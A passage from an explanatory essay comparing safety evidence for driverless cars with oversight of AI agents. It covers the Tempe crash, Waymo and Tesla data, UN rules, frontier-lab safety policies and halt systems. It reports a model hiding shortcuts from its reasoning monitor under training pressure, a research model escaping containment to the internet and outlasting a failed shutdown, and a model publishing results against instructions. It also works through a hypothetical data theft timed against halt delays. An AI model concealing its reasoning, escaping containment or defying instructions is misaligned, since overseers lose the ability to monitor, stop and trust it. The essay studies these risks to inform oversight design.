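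An audit also usually comes after the agents have acted. The company can use it to fix the agents before the next run, but not to recall an email they have already sent.

### AI monitors that refer cases to people

An AI monitor can read every action and send the suspicious ones to a person. METR does something similar when it evaluates a model, which involves about 1,000 runs. AI models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacks, some people also flag runs by hand, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs. Reviewing the runs without AI would be tedious. But METR reviews finished runs to get the scores right, and can take a week or more over the whole evaluation. A monitor that has to prevent harm must flag an action before it takes effect.

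Suppose 12 of the 1.2 million actions are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would send people about 11 dangerous actions and 1,200 harmless ones. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 60 hours instead of 3,325. But there would be around 110 false alarms for every real one, and people doing that kind of work tend to start approving actions out of habit. If reviewers recognised 80% of the dangerous actions they saw, the overall catch rate would be 72%. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 90%, because they never see what the monitor misses. Similarly, a Level 3 driver gets no warning of hazards that the car does not recognise.

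Employers can measure both parts by planting dangerous actions, then counting how many the monitor flags and how many of those the reviewers stop. A good result might not last if agents learn to recognise tests, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a major challenge for safety testing. They also warn that when companies use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight. An attacker could design content whose summary looks harmless, so that a reviewer who trusts the summary approves the attack.

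### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor more information. A command to copy a customer database could be a routine backup or a theft, and the agent's reasoning may show which.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was not necessarily taking fewer of them. Google used the result to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

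The finding shows that training can make reasoning less useful to a monitor without anyone intending it. It concerns shortcuts in one training run, so it doesn't show how often a working agent would leave out something dangerous. Even at the lower figure of 11.2%, some shortcuts went unmentioned. A monitor can treat an admission in the reasoning as a good reason to stop an agent, but the lack of an admission isn't a sign of safety, so the monitor still has to look at what the agent did.

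### Workspaces where people can undo mistakes

A company can also let an agent work on a copy of its code or data, with no connection to the real systems, and apply the changes only after a person has reviewed them. The agent can then take thousands of actions without approval, because a mistake affects only the copy. Gardhouse and colleagues worried that an agent might leave no safe state to return to, but here the company can return to the untouched original.

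A person still has to review the work at the end. If an agent changes 6,000 lines of code overnight and a person can properly check 400 lines an hour, the review takes 15 hours. The person may be tempted to run the tests and accept everything. Reviewing long tasks in smaller batches would help, because a person could catch an early error before the agent had built a day's work on it.

Restoring a copy can't undo some actions. If an agent sends a password to an outside website, deleting the workspace doesn't make the password secret again, so the workspace also needs limits on network access. Other jobs need contact with the real world. Claude could have practised running a shop with simulated customers, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that an improved version that did much better in Anthropic's offices lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and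 ordered live fish.

A search of DNA databases is much better suited to a closed workspace. The agents can work on copies of the data, and a laboratory can test the most promising results before anyone relies on them. For this kind of work, 1.2 million unreviewed actions may be acceptable.

### Whether oversight fails gradually or suddenly

METR's measurements might seem to show that agents become less reliable gradually as tasks get longer. Rearranging a formula from METR (2026) gives the chance of success as

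*p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

where *t* is the human task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. The curve is smooth by construction, so its smoothness is not evidence, but its steepness comes from the data. With a 12-hour horizon and an invented *β* of 1, success is 80% on three-hour tasks and reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. With a *β* of 2, those lengths are six hours and 72 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because accurate ones would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

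In OpenAI's own work, success appears to decline gradually as tasks get longer, from 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, which are roughly 15 times as long. This comparison holds only if both figures describe similar work.

But difficulty may not rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed much faster. A company that moved its agents from three-minute to 30-minute tasks without trouble would therefore probably be wrong to expect the next tenfold increase, to five hours, to go just as well. Graduated autonomy needs new evidence at each new task length.

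Averages also hide sharp differences between tasks. On tasks close to the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. All these figures measure whether agents finish a task, not whether they cause harm, and an agent may fail harmlessly or take a dangerous step while succeeding.

The limit on how much a person can review may be more abrupt. If each action takes ten seconds to review, one person can just keep up with six agents. A seventh adds 60 actions an hour that nobody has time to review, so the backlog reaches 480 actions after eight hours. A company can raise this limit by hiring another reviewer or by having people review fewer actions. Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who cannot understand the work at all, but a more expert reviewer or an automatic test might be able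 to check it.

Task length alone therefore doesn't force a company to go from full supervision to none. Partial oversight is hardest when, all at once, actions are irreversible, steps depend on one another, no test can check the results and the work can't be done on a copy. An agent that defends a live computer network during an attack may face all of these conditions and may also have only seconds to act.

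## Removing the driver: the evidence demanded of driverless cars

Companies that develop driverless cars usually test them first with a paid safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Eventually they have to decide whether the car can drive without one. Most of their evidence by then comes from supervised driving, so they need to know how well the drivers supervised and what the car would have done alone.

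### The fatal test in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

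The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car gave no alert until it was over. That left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond, whereas drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average.

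An operator watching the road would not have needed the alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. This operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Oversight was feasible in the sense nuclear regulators use, but Uber had done little to make it reliable. In autumn 2017 it had cut its test crews from two people to one so that it could run more cars, and it had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. It filmed each operator but rarely checked the video, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year.

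Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention live and left Volvo's braking on. In a simulation of the crash, its revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

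Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators said they often encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. If an attentive operator braked for a pedestrian, the trip ended safely and the fault in the software remained. A long record of safe supervised trips is therefore weak evidence for removing the driver unless somebody works out what the car would have done alone.

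### How many miles would be enough

The most direct evidence would be a driverless record so long that a dangerous car would almost certainly have crashed. Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing in each mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a company needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

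*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

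The 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths, and a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so just under four million miles without one would be enough to show that the car matches the human injury rate.

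Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By early 2026 Google's project, now Waymo, was driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But its cars were carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the evidence about deaths arrives years after the decision to remove the driver.

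### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo, whose engineers had watched Google employees stop paying attention in 2012, describes its approach in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). In a new place, people first drive the cars by hand. The software then drives with a trained operator on board. Waymo removes the operator only after a separate review, its most detailed.

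When an operator takes over from the software, Waymo simulates what would have happened if they had not. If the simulated car crashes, engineers estimate how severe the crash would have been and add it to the predicted crash rate. They also test new software on recordings of old drives. Both methods depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about this. For example, if simulated cyclists always swerved in time, the software would look safer than it is.

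An empty car also has to handle its own breakdowns. Waymo specifies backup steering and brakes, and uses closed courses to test how the car responds to faults. It can therefore test part of driverless operation while people are still on board or nearby.

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues list the twelve criteria that Waymo now uses to review a release. One compares the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled human driver who is sober and watching the hazard. Others cover the predicted crash rate, traffic rules, cybersecurity, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and how often a car blocks traffic. The specialist in charge of each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, who make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release, refuse it, or limit how far and where the cars may drive.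 A separate team writes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole process keeps risk acceptably low.

Favarò and colleagues do not publish the pass marks, and say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum standards. The board weighs the twelve results together instead of adding them into a single score, so one bad result does not necessarily stop a release. This is sensible when the criteria measure such different things, but outsiders can see only what kinds of evidence Waymo considered, not how good that evidence had to be. The people who set the targets, assess the results and check the argument all work for Waymo.

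### Starting with a few cars

A company can choose how many cars to run without a driver, and where, even though it can't partly remove the driver from any one car. In early 2020 Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and 5 to 10% of them (50 to 200 rides) had no driver. Webb and colleagues call this approach "purposeful gradualism".

| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
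| September 2020 | 74,000 |
| February 2023 | 1 million |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Starting small limits the damage if the company has misjudged how safe the car is. If Waymo's cars had injured people at ten times the human rate, the expected number of injuries over the first 74,000 miles would have been about 0.6. At 4 million miles a week, it would be about 31 a week.

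A small trial also reveals fewer faults. A fault that causes one crash per million miles has only about a 7% chance of causing one within 74,000 miles. Waymo (2023) recorded two collisions serious enough to report to the police during the first million driverless miles, but even that distance could reveal only fairly common faults. Each time the fleet grows, the public is therefore exposed to faults that the previous stage was too small to reveal.

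Waymo also expands the operating conditions in stages. It needs separate approval, for example, to move from streets with a 25 mph limit to faster roads, or to drive in denser fog. Favarò and colleagues describe capping the fleet's total mileage and releasing new software to some of the cars first, while staff check whether those cars perform as predicted. Regulators sometimes have to approve an expansion too. California's motor vehicle department approved wider operating conditions for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

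### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo compares its number of crashes up to June 2026 with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
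| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between three serious crashes and 58, even though three is a small number. The upper 95% confidence limit for a count of three is about nine, which is still 85% fewer than 58.

The comparison depends on the human baseline. Waymo built it from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties it serves. It included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, so counting it once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

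An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raised its figure for the injury-crash rate of human drivers. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows use no such correction, so the case for Waymo doesn't depend on it. Waymo also publishes the data so other researchers can check the calculations, and journals have reviewed the methods.

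The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right baseline for measuring how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but it doesn't show whether the car drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo's advantage is smaller in front-to-rear collisions. It had 88 that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, and they made up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these a person may have driven into the back of a Waymo car. The counts do not show how often the Waymo car had stopped for no good reason.

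Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the company says it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. That figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national rate of road deaths that includes freeways, motorcycles and lorries.

### Why a good record may not carry over

The 3/*p* rule assumes that every mile tests the same car under the same conditions, but Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions. If a company driving 4 million miles a week released new software every four weeks, each version would cover 16 million miles. If no one died in those miles, they would show only that the version's death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate.

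Most of the software stays the same from one version to the next, so discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a specialist mailing list, a safety researcher makes a related objection that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage, although no company would release a car without taking many precautions first. Safe miles should add to the confidence those precautions justify. But the researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Companies and their critics may disagree about how high that initial confidence should be.

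New cities also weaken the inference. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline in San Francisco, but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its website shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, based on having none in only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, so a car no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's good results elsewhere make luck a less likely explanation, but the Atlanta record adds little evidence of its own.

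The cities Waymo serves get no appreciable snow, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A record from those places cannot justify removing the driver on an icy mountain road. Failures in different cars are also not always independent. If an update contains a fault that appears only when the traffic lights go out, the cars may drive millions of miles before it has any effect, and then hundreds of them may make the same mistake on the same evening.

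### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car from the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it too began removing people from its cars in stages, running a few without a monitor while others kept theirs. By October 2026, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a document from the US road safety regulator, put the number of Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis at about 1,000. The Cybercab is a two-seater that Tesla designed for driverless service.

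Much less is public about how Tesla decided that its cars were ready. Tesla has an enormous amount of supervised driving to learn from, because customers use its Full Self-Driving software in their own cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter piece critical of the company, quotes Tesla's claim that this software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, but disputes the figure. Even if the figure is right, it measures the software and the driver together. If drivers prevented 95% of the major collisions the software would otherwise have, it would have 20 times as many without them, or about 2.2 times as many as human drivers. Before Tesla could use those miles to justify removing the driver, it would need to know what share of collisions drivers prevent, or simulate what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo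 does.

The crash record so far is hard to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a test driver on board, so they count against the supervised stage rather than the driverless one. The low speeds of the driverless crashes suggest they were minor.

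Reports about the Model Y robotaxis also need careful reading. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Dallas in which a car drove over a pothole at 29 mph near a work zone and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. That would be a bad sign, but a small fleet's crash rate can change a lot by chance, especially as the fleet moves into new areas.

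A crash count is of little use without the miles driven and a baseline for the same streets. Measured against Waymo's human baseline for Austin, Tesla would need about 0.9 million driverless miles without an injury crash to show that its cars have fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. For serious injury crashes, it would need about 18 million. If 1,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover the first distance in nine days and the second in six months. Tesla could therefore produce useful evidence fairly quickly if it published its mileage and crashes as fully as Waymo does.

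Crash statistics do not capture all dangerous driving. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition included three links to video footage, and NHTSA's summary lists no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to open an investigation. If the allegation is true, a clean crash record would not excuse the speeding, because a car can speed past a school many times before it hits a child.

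### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without a person ready to take over. It adopted two versions, one for countries that approve each model before sale and one for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to allow for cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

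The older Regulation 157 sets specific numbers for Level 3 cars to meet, such as the ten-second wait for a driver. The new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests and more on how the manufacturer manages safety, on its safety case and on what happens after release, according to the drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation* (2026).

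The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers, for example, who looks for hazards and who has to act on them, and auditors must check it. This requirement addresses what went wrong at Uber, whose test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan in 2018. An audit could have found those gaps before a crash.

The safety case must then show that the car can do the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes three kinds of testing to support the safety case. Simulation can repeat a rare danger, such as a child running out from behind a van, thousands of times with small variations. Track tests can show whether the real car brakes as the simulated one does, and driving on public roads can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible.

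After release, manufacturers must monitor their cars and report how they perform, and each car must record data relevant to safety. These duties matter because a company cannot measure rare harms before release. But reporting protects people only if somebody acts on it, so a regulator that learns of a fault affecting the whole fleet needs the power and the willingness to take the cars off the road.

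Everyone knows what a car must do to pass a fixed test, although a manufacturer can tune the car to the test. A safety case is harder to judge because the authority must assess a long argument written by a company that knows far more about the car than the authority does, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. China is writing national rules based on the United Nations draft but with more detailed provisions, which may reduce that problem within its own market.

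### What "unreasonable risk" leaves undecided

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must show their cars pose "no unreasonable risk" and perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Waymo uses almost the same phrase for its own goal, and neither phrase specifies how much risk is acceptable.

Who counts as a competent driver is an open question. In the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes. If the standard is a sober driver, and assuming none of those crashes would have happened without alcohol, the death rate to beat falls from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A company would then need to drive about 465 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Waymo's published crash comparison uses all drivers as its baseline, so it does not settle the question either.

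Another question is whether a lower total excuses a higher risk for some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in vehicles and 20 cyclists over some period, and driverless cars would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but cyclist deaths would rise from 20 to 30. A regulator who looked at the total would approve the cars, but a cyclist might reasonably object. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) found that earlier United Nations and European rules took human driving as the baseline but left it unclear which kinds of harm counted and how to deal with anything beyond overall accident figures.

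The phrase also does not specify how certain a company must be about its car's safety. A manufacturer might estimate that its car is twice as safe as a human driver but be unable to rule out that it is half as safe. Releasing 20 such cars in one suburb may be reasonable even if releasing 20,000 would not be. Waymo's board can allow a small release but not a large one by capping mileage, and a regulator could attach similar limits to an approval.

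### Remote assistance

People still help driverless cars. When a Waymo car has trouble interpreting something, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the car's sensor data, confirms or corrects the car's interpretation, and may direct it to pull over. The car does all the driving throughout, and the assistant cannot steer it. Webb and colleagues state that the cars do not need this help for anything "safety-critical or latency-sensitive", that is, dependent on a fast response.

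This is partial oversight with ample time to respond. If the car can wait safely, a half-second signal delay makes no difference, and the assistant can take a minute to think. An assistant who had to brake for a pedestrian over a mobile network would be in a worse position than the operator in Tempe, who had a view of the road and a brake pedal.

Remote assistance can still fail if the assistant makes a mistake. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote assistant gave it a wrong instruction. A driverless car, like a Level 3 car, may also fail to request help because its software has high confidence in a wrong interpretation. Uber's software in Tempe never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so a remote assistant would not have been alerted to her until it was too late.

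Remote assistants may receive requests from too many cars at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Waymo said afterwards that the backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. For example, if 500 cars send requests within a minute and 20 assistants take 30 seconds over each one, the last car waits about 12 minutes. A car that waits in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause a collision behind it. A company therefore has to plan for peak demand as well as average demand, and a long wait will be less dangerous if its cars can find a safe place to stop.

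Motorhead counts five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in the latest American crash reports, and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have reached Level 4. Whether they do depends on what the operators did. A car could still be Level 4 if it had already stopped safely before an operator moved it. But if the car needed the operator to avoid a crash, the operator was acting as a safety driver from outside the car, with a slower connection to the brakes.

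## Removing live review from AI agents: the evidence developers offer

An AI agent that acts too fast for anyone to stop it is in much the same position as a driverless car, but its safety record is harder to measure than that of Waymo's cars, which have driven 271 million miles without a driver. A company that wants to run such an agent has to rely on tests, limits on what the agent can access, and its developer's rules about monitoring.

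### Where developers expect monitoring to fail

Most developers organise their safety policies around capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine companies' policies. Many of the thresholds concern what a model could help a person do, such as build a weapon, rather than whether people can supervise the model.

Google DeepMind came closest to saying when supervision would stop working. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework describe two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out what would help achieve a goal, including avoiding oversight. A model is at the first level if Google cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control without added safeguards. Google proposes to respond with an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model is at the second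 level if Google cannot rule this out even with the monitor running, and the framework leaves the response to further research. A model that can hide its plans from a monitor might also hide that ability from testers, so Google might not know when a model had reached the second level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model may also be able to escape the environment meant to contain it.

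OpenAI's response included much more monitoring. The company had already extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools in August, through *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The August rules do not include a level of ability at which monitoring would no longer be enough.

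Anthropic's 2025 policy set a different test for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to "acceptable levels", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. This puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves "acceptable" open. In August 2026 Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower development so that safeguards could catch up.

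Each company judges its own models against these thresholds. The Singapore Consensus still gives research priority to "clear, operationalizable red lines" for abilities that undermine control, so Bengio and colleagues evidently do not consider the existing ones good enough.

### OpenAI's review before each wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI must review both the model and its safeguards (rules summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

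During research, OpenAI runs the model in a restricted environment without internet access, because it does not yet think that training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. From then on, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour, automated checks of risky actions and monitoring. For public release, it adds outside testing of the most capable models and investigates misuse afterwards.

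Containment is therefore the safeguard that OpenAI trusts most during research and the first one it gives up. Good behaviour in a closed environment is limited evidence of how a model will behave with access to a company's messages and code. OpenAI gets somewhat better evidence by replaying records of past coding work and observing what the new model does. Moving from contained to uncontained use is still a large step, even though OpenAI's own employees use the model before the public does.

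*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI as "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's reviews also remain internal. A company safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

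### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have stopped the run but failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

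OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It closed the gap at two independent layers and decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved.

A question to a chatbot is a minor harm, but the incident matters because the model kept running even though the monitor and the person both responded quickly. A company that had tested only its alarms would therefore have overestimated its oversight.

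### What a 35-second halt can prevent

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a monitor or a person marks a job to be stopped, the system rejects the job's next request for output, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from stored permissions that take time to expire. If Control Room fails, the model's output stops too. The system covers research, while OpenAI's customer services have separate means of shutting down.

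The 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. OpenAI's August rules aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the job. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, halting would take up about 1% of the total time.

In a hypothetical theft, an agent copies 1,000 gigabytes of data to an outside server at one gigabit per second, in small pieces that each need a new instruction from the model. The whole copy would take about two hours and 13 minutes.

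| When someone orders the halt | Data copied before output stops |
|---|---|
| As copying starts | 4 GB |
| After 15 minutes | 117 GB |
| After one hour | 454 GB |
| After 2 hours 48 minutes | All 1,000 GB |

The second row matches the slowest detection time consistent with the September alert, and the last row roughly matches when someone stopped that run. Eliminating the 35-second delay would reduce the amount stolen by about 4 GB in each of the first three rows, while detecting the theft after five minutes instead of 15 would reduce it by 75 GB.

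Large teams of agents can do a lot in the 35 seconds between the order to stop and the end of output. OpenAI mentions a project that used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one action a minute, together they would take about 5,800 actions in that time.

A halt works well against harm that builds up over many actions, such as a long intrusion or a team of agents running up a large bill. It cannot recall a sent email or prevent a deletion that takes one second. Programs that the agent has already started may keep running after the company blocks new output from the model, so the company also needs a way to stop programs and cut connections. Halting an agent can also cause harm, for example by leaving a database unusable when the agent is halfway through moving it.

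In another incident, a model published its results on a public coding site after OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. If the results had been a customer's medical records, closing the post would have helped that customer very little.

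The September failure is also a reason to test the stop button as thoroughly as the model. About 300 surprise drills without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a halt fails less than once in 100 attempts. The drills require few resources and would also show whether the people on duty know what to do.

### A safety case for one unsupervised task

An agent that defends a computer network at night is a plausible candidate for working without live review. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, can spread through an office before anyone on call has opened a laptop. The following case is for an invented company whose agent is allowed only to disconnect an office laptop that seems to be under attack.

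| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent wrongly disconnects a laptop in fewer than one alert in 1,000 and stops at least 90% of the kinds of attack tested |
| Operating conditions | Office laptops, 8 pm to 6 am, the tested version of the model and one source of alerts |
| Worst outcome | The agent cuts off 50 employees until morning, or misses an attack that then spreads |
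| Test evidence | 3,000 real alerts that the agent judged without power to act, with no wrong disconnection, and 29 staged attacks, all stopped |
| Containment | The agent's credentials only allow it to disconnect laptops, and a separate program stops it after 50 a night |
| Reversibility | The help desk can reconnect a laptop within a minute, but cannot restore a missed call or unsaved work |
| Signs that withdraw permission | Four wrong disconnections in 30 nights, a missed staged attack, any attempt to use another system, reaching the limit of 50, or a new model version |

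The figure of 3,000 alerts comes from the rule Kalra and Paddock applied to miles. At 30 alerts a night, collecting them would take 100 nights, during which staff would make the real decisions. The 29 attacks are enough because an agent that stopped only 90% of attacks would have less than a 5% chance of stopping 29 in a row. Four wrong disconnections in 30 nights would be strong evidence against the claim, since an agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 would make that many in only about 1% of such periods.

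Most of the protection comes from the credentials and the limit. Even if the 3,000 alerts are unrepresentative, the agent can wrongly disconnect at most 50 laptops. The same limit applies if an attacker tricks it into disconnecting them. The case is weaker on missed attacks, because night staff who trust the agent may respond more slowly than before. The company should therefore measure their response times with the agent in place.

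A broader task would be much harder to defend. If the company told the agent to "keep the network secure" and gave it an administrator's access, at worst the company could lose every server and backup. It could no longer list every action the agent might take, so it could not test each one or say how to reverse it.

### Why the evidence is weaker than for cars

Developers can learn little about how an agent will handle a lawsuit from 1,000 invoices it completed safely, whereas a mile driven on one city street is a fair guide to a mile on the next. OpenAI's existing tests missed unwanted behaviour in its long-running model, so the company found it only after employees had started using the model. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. The new monitor checks the whole course of the work instead of single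 actions.

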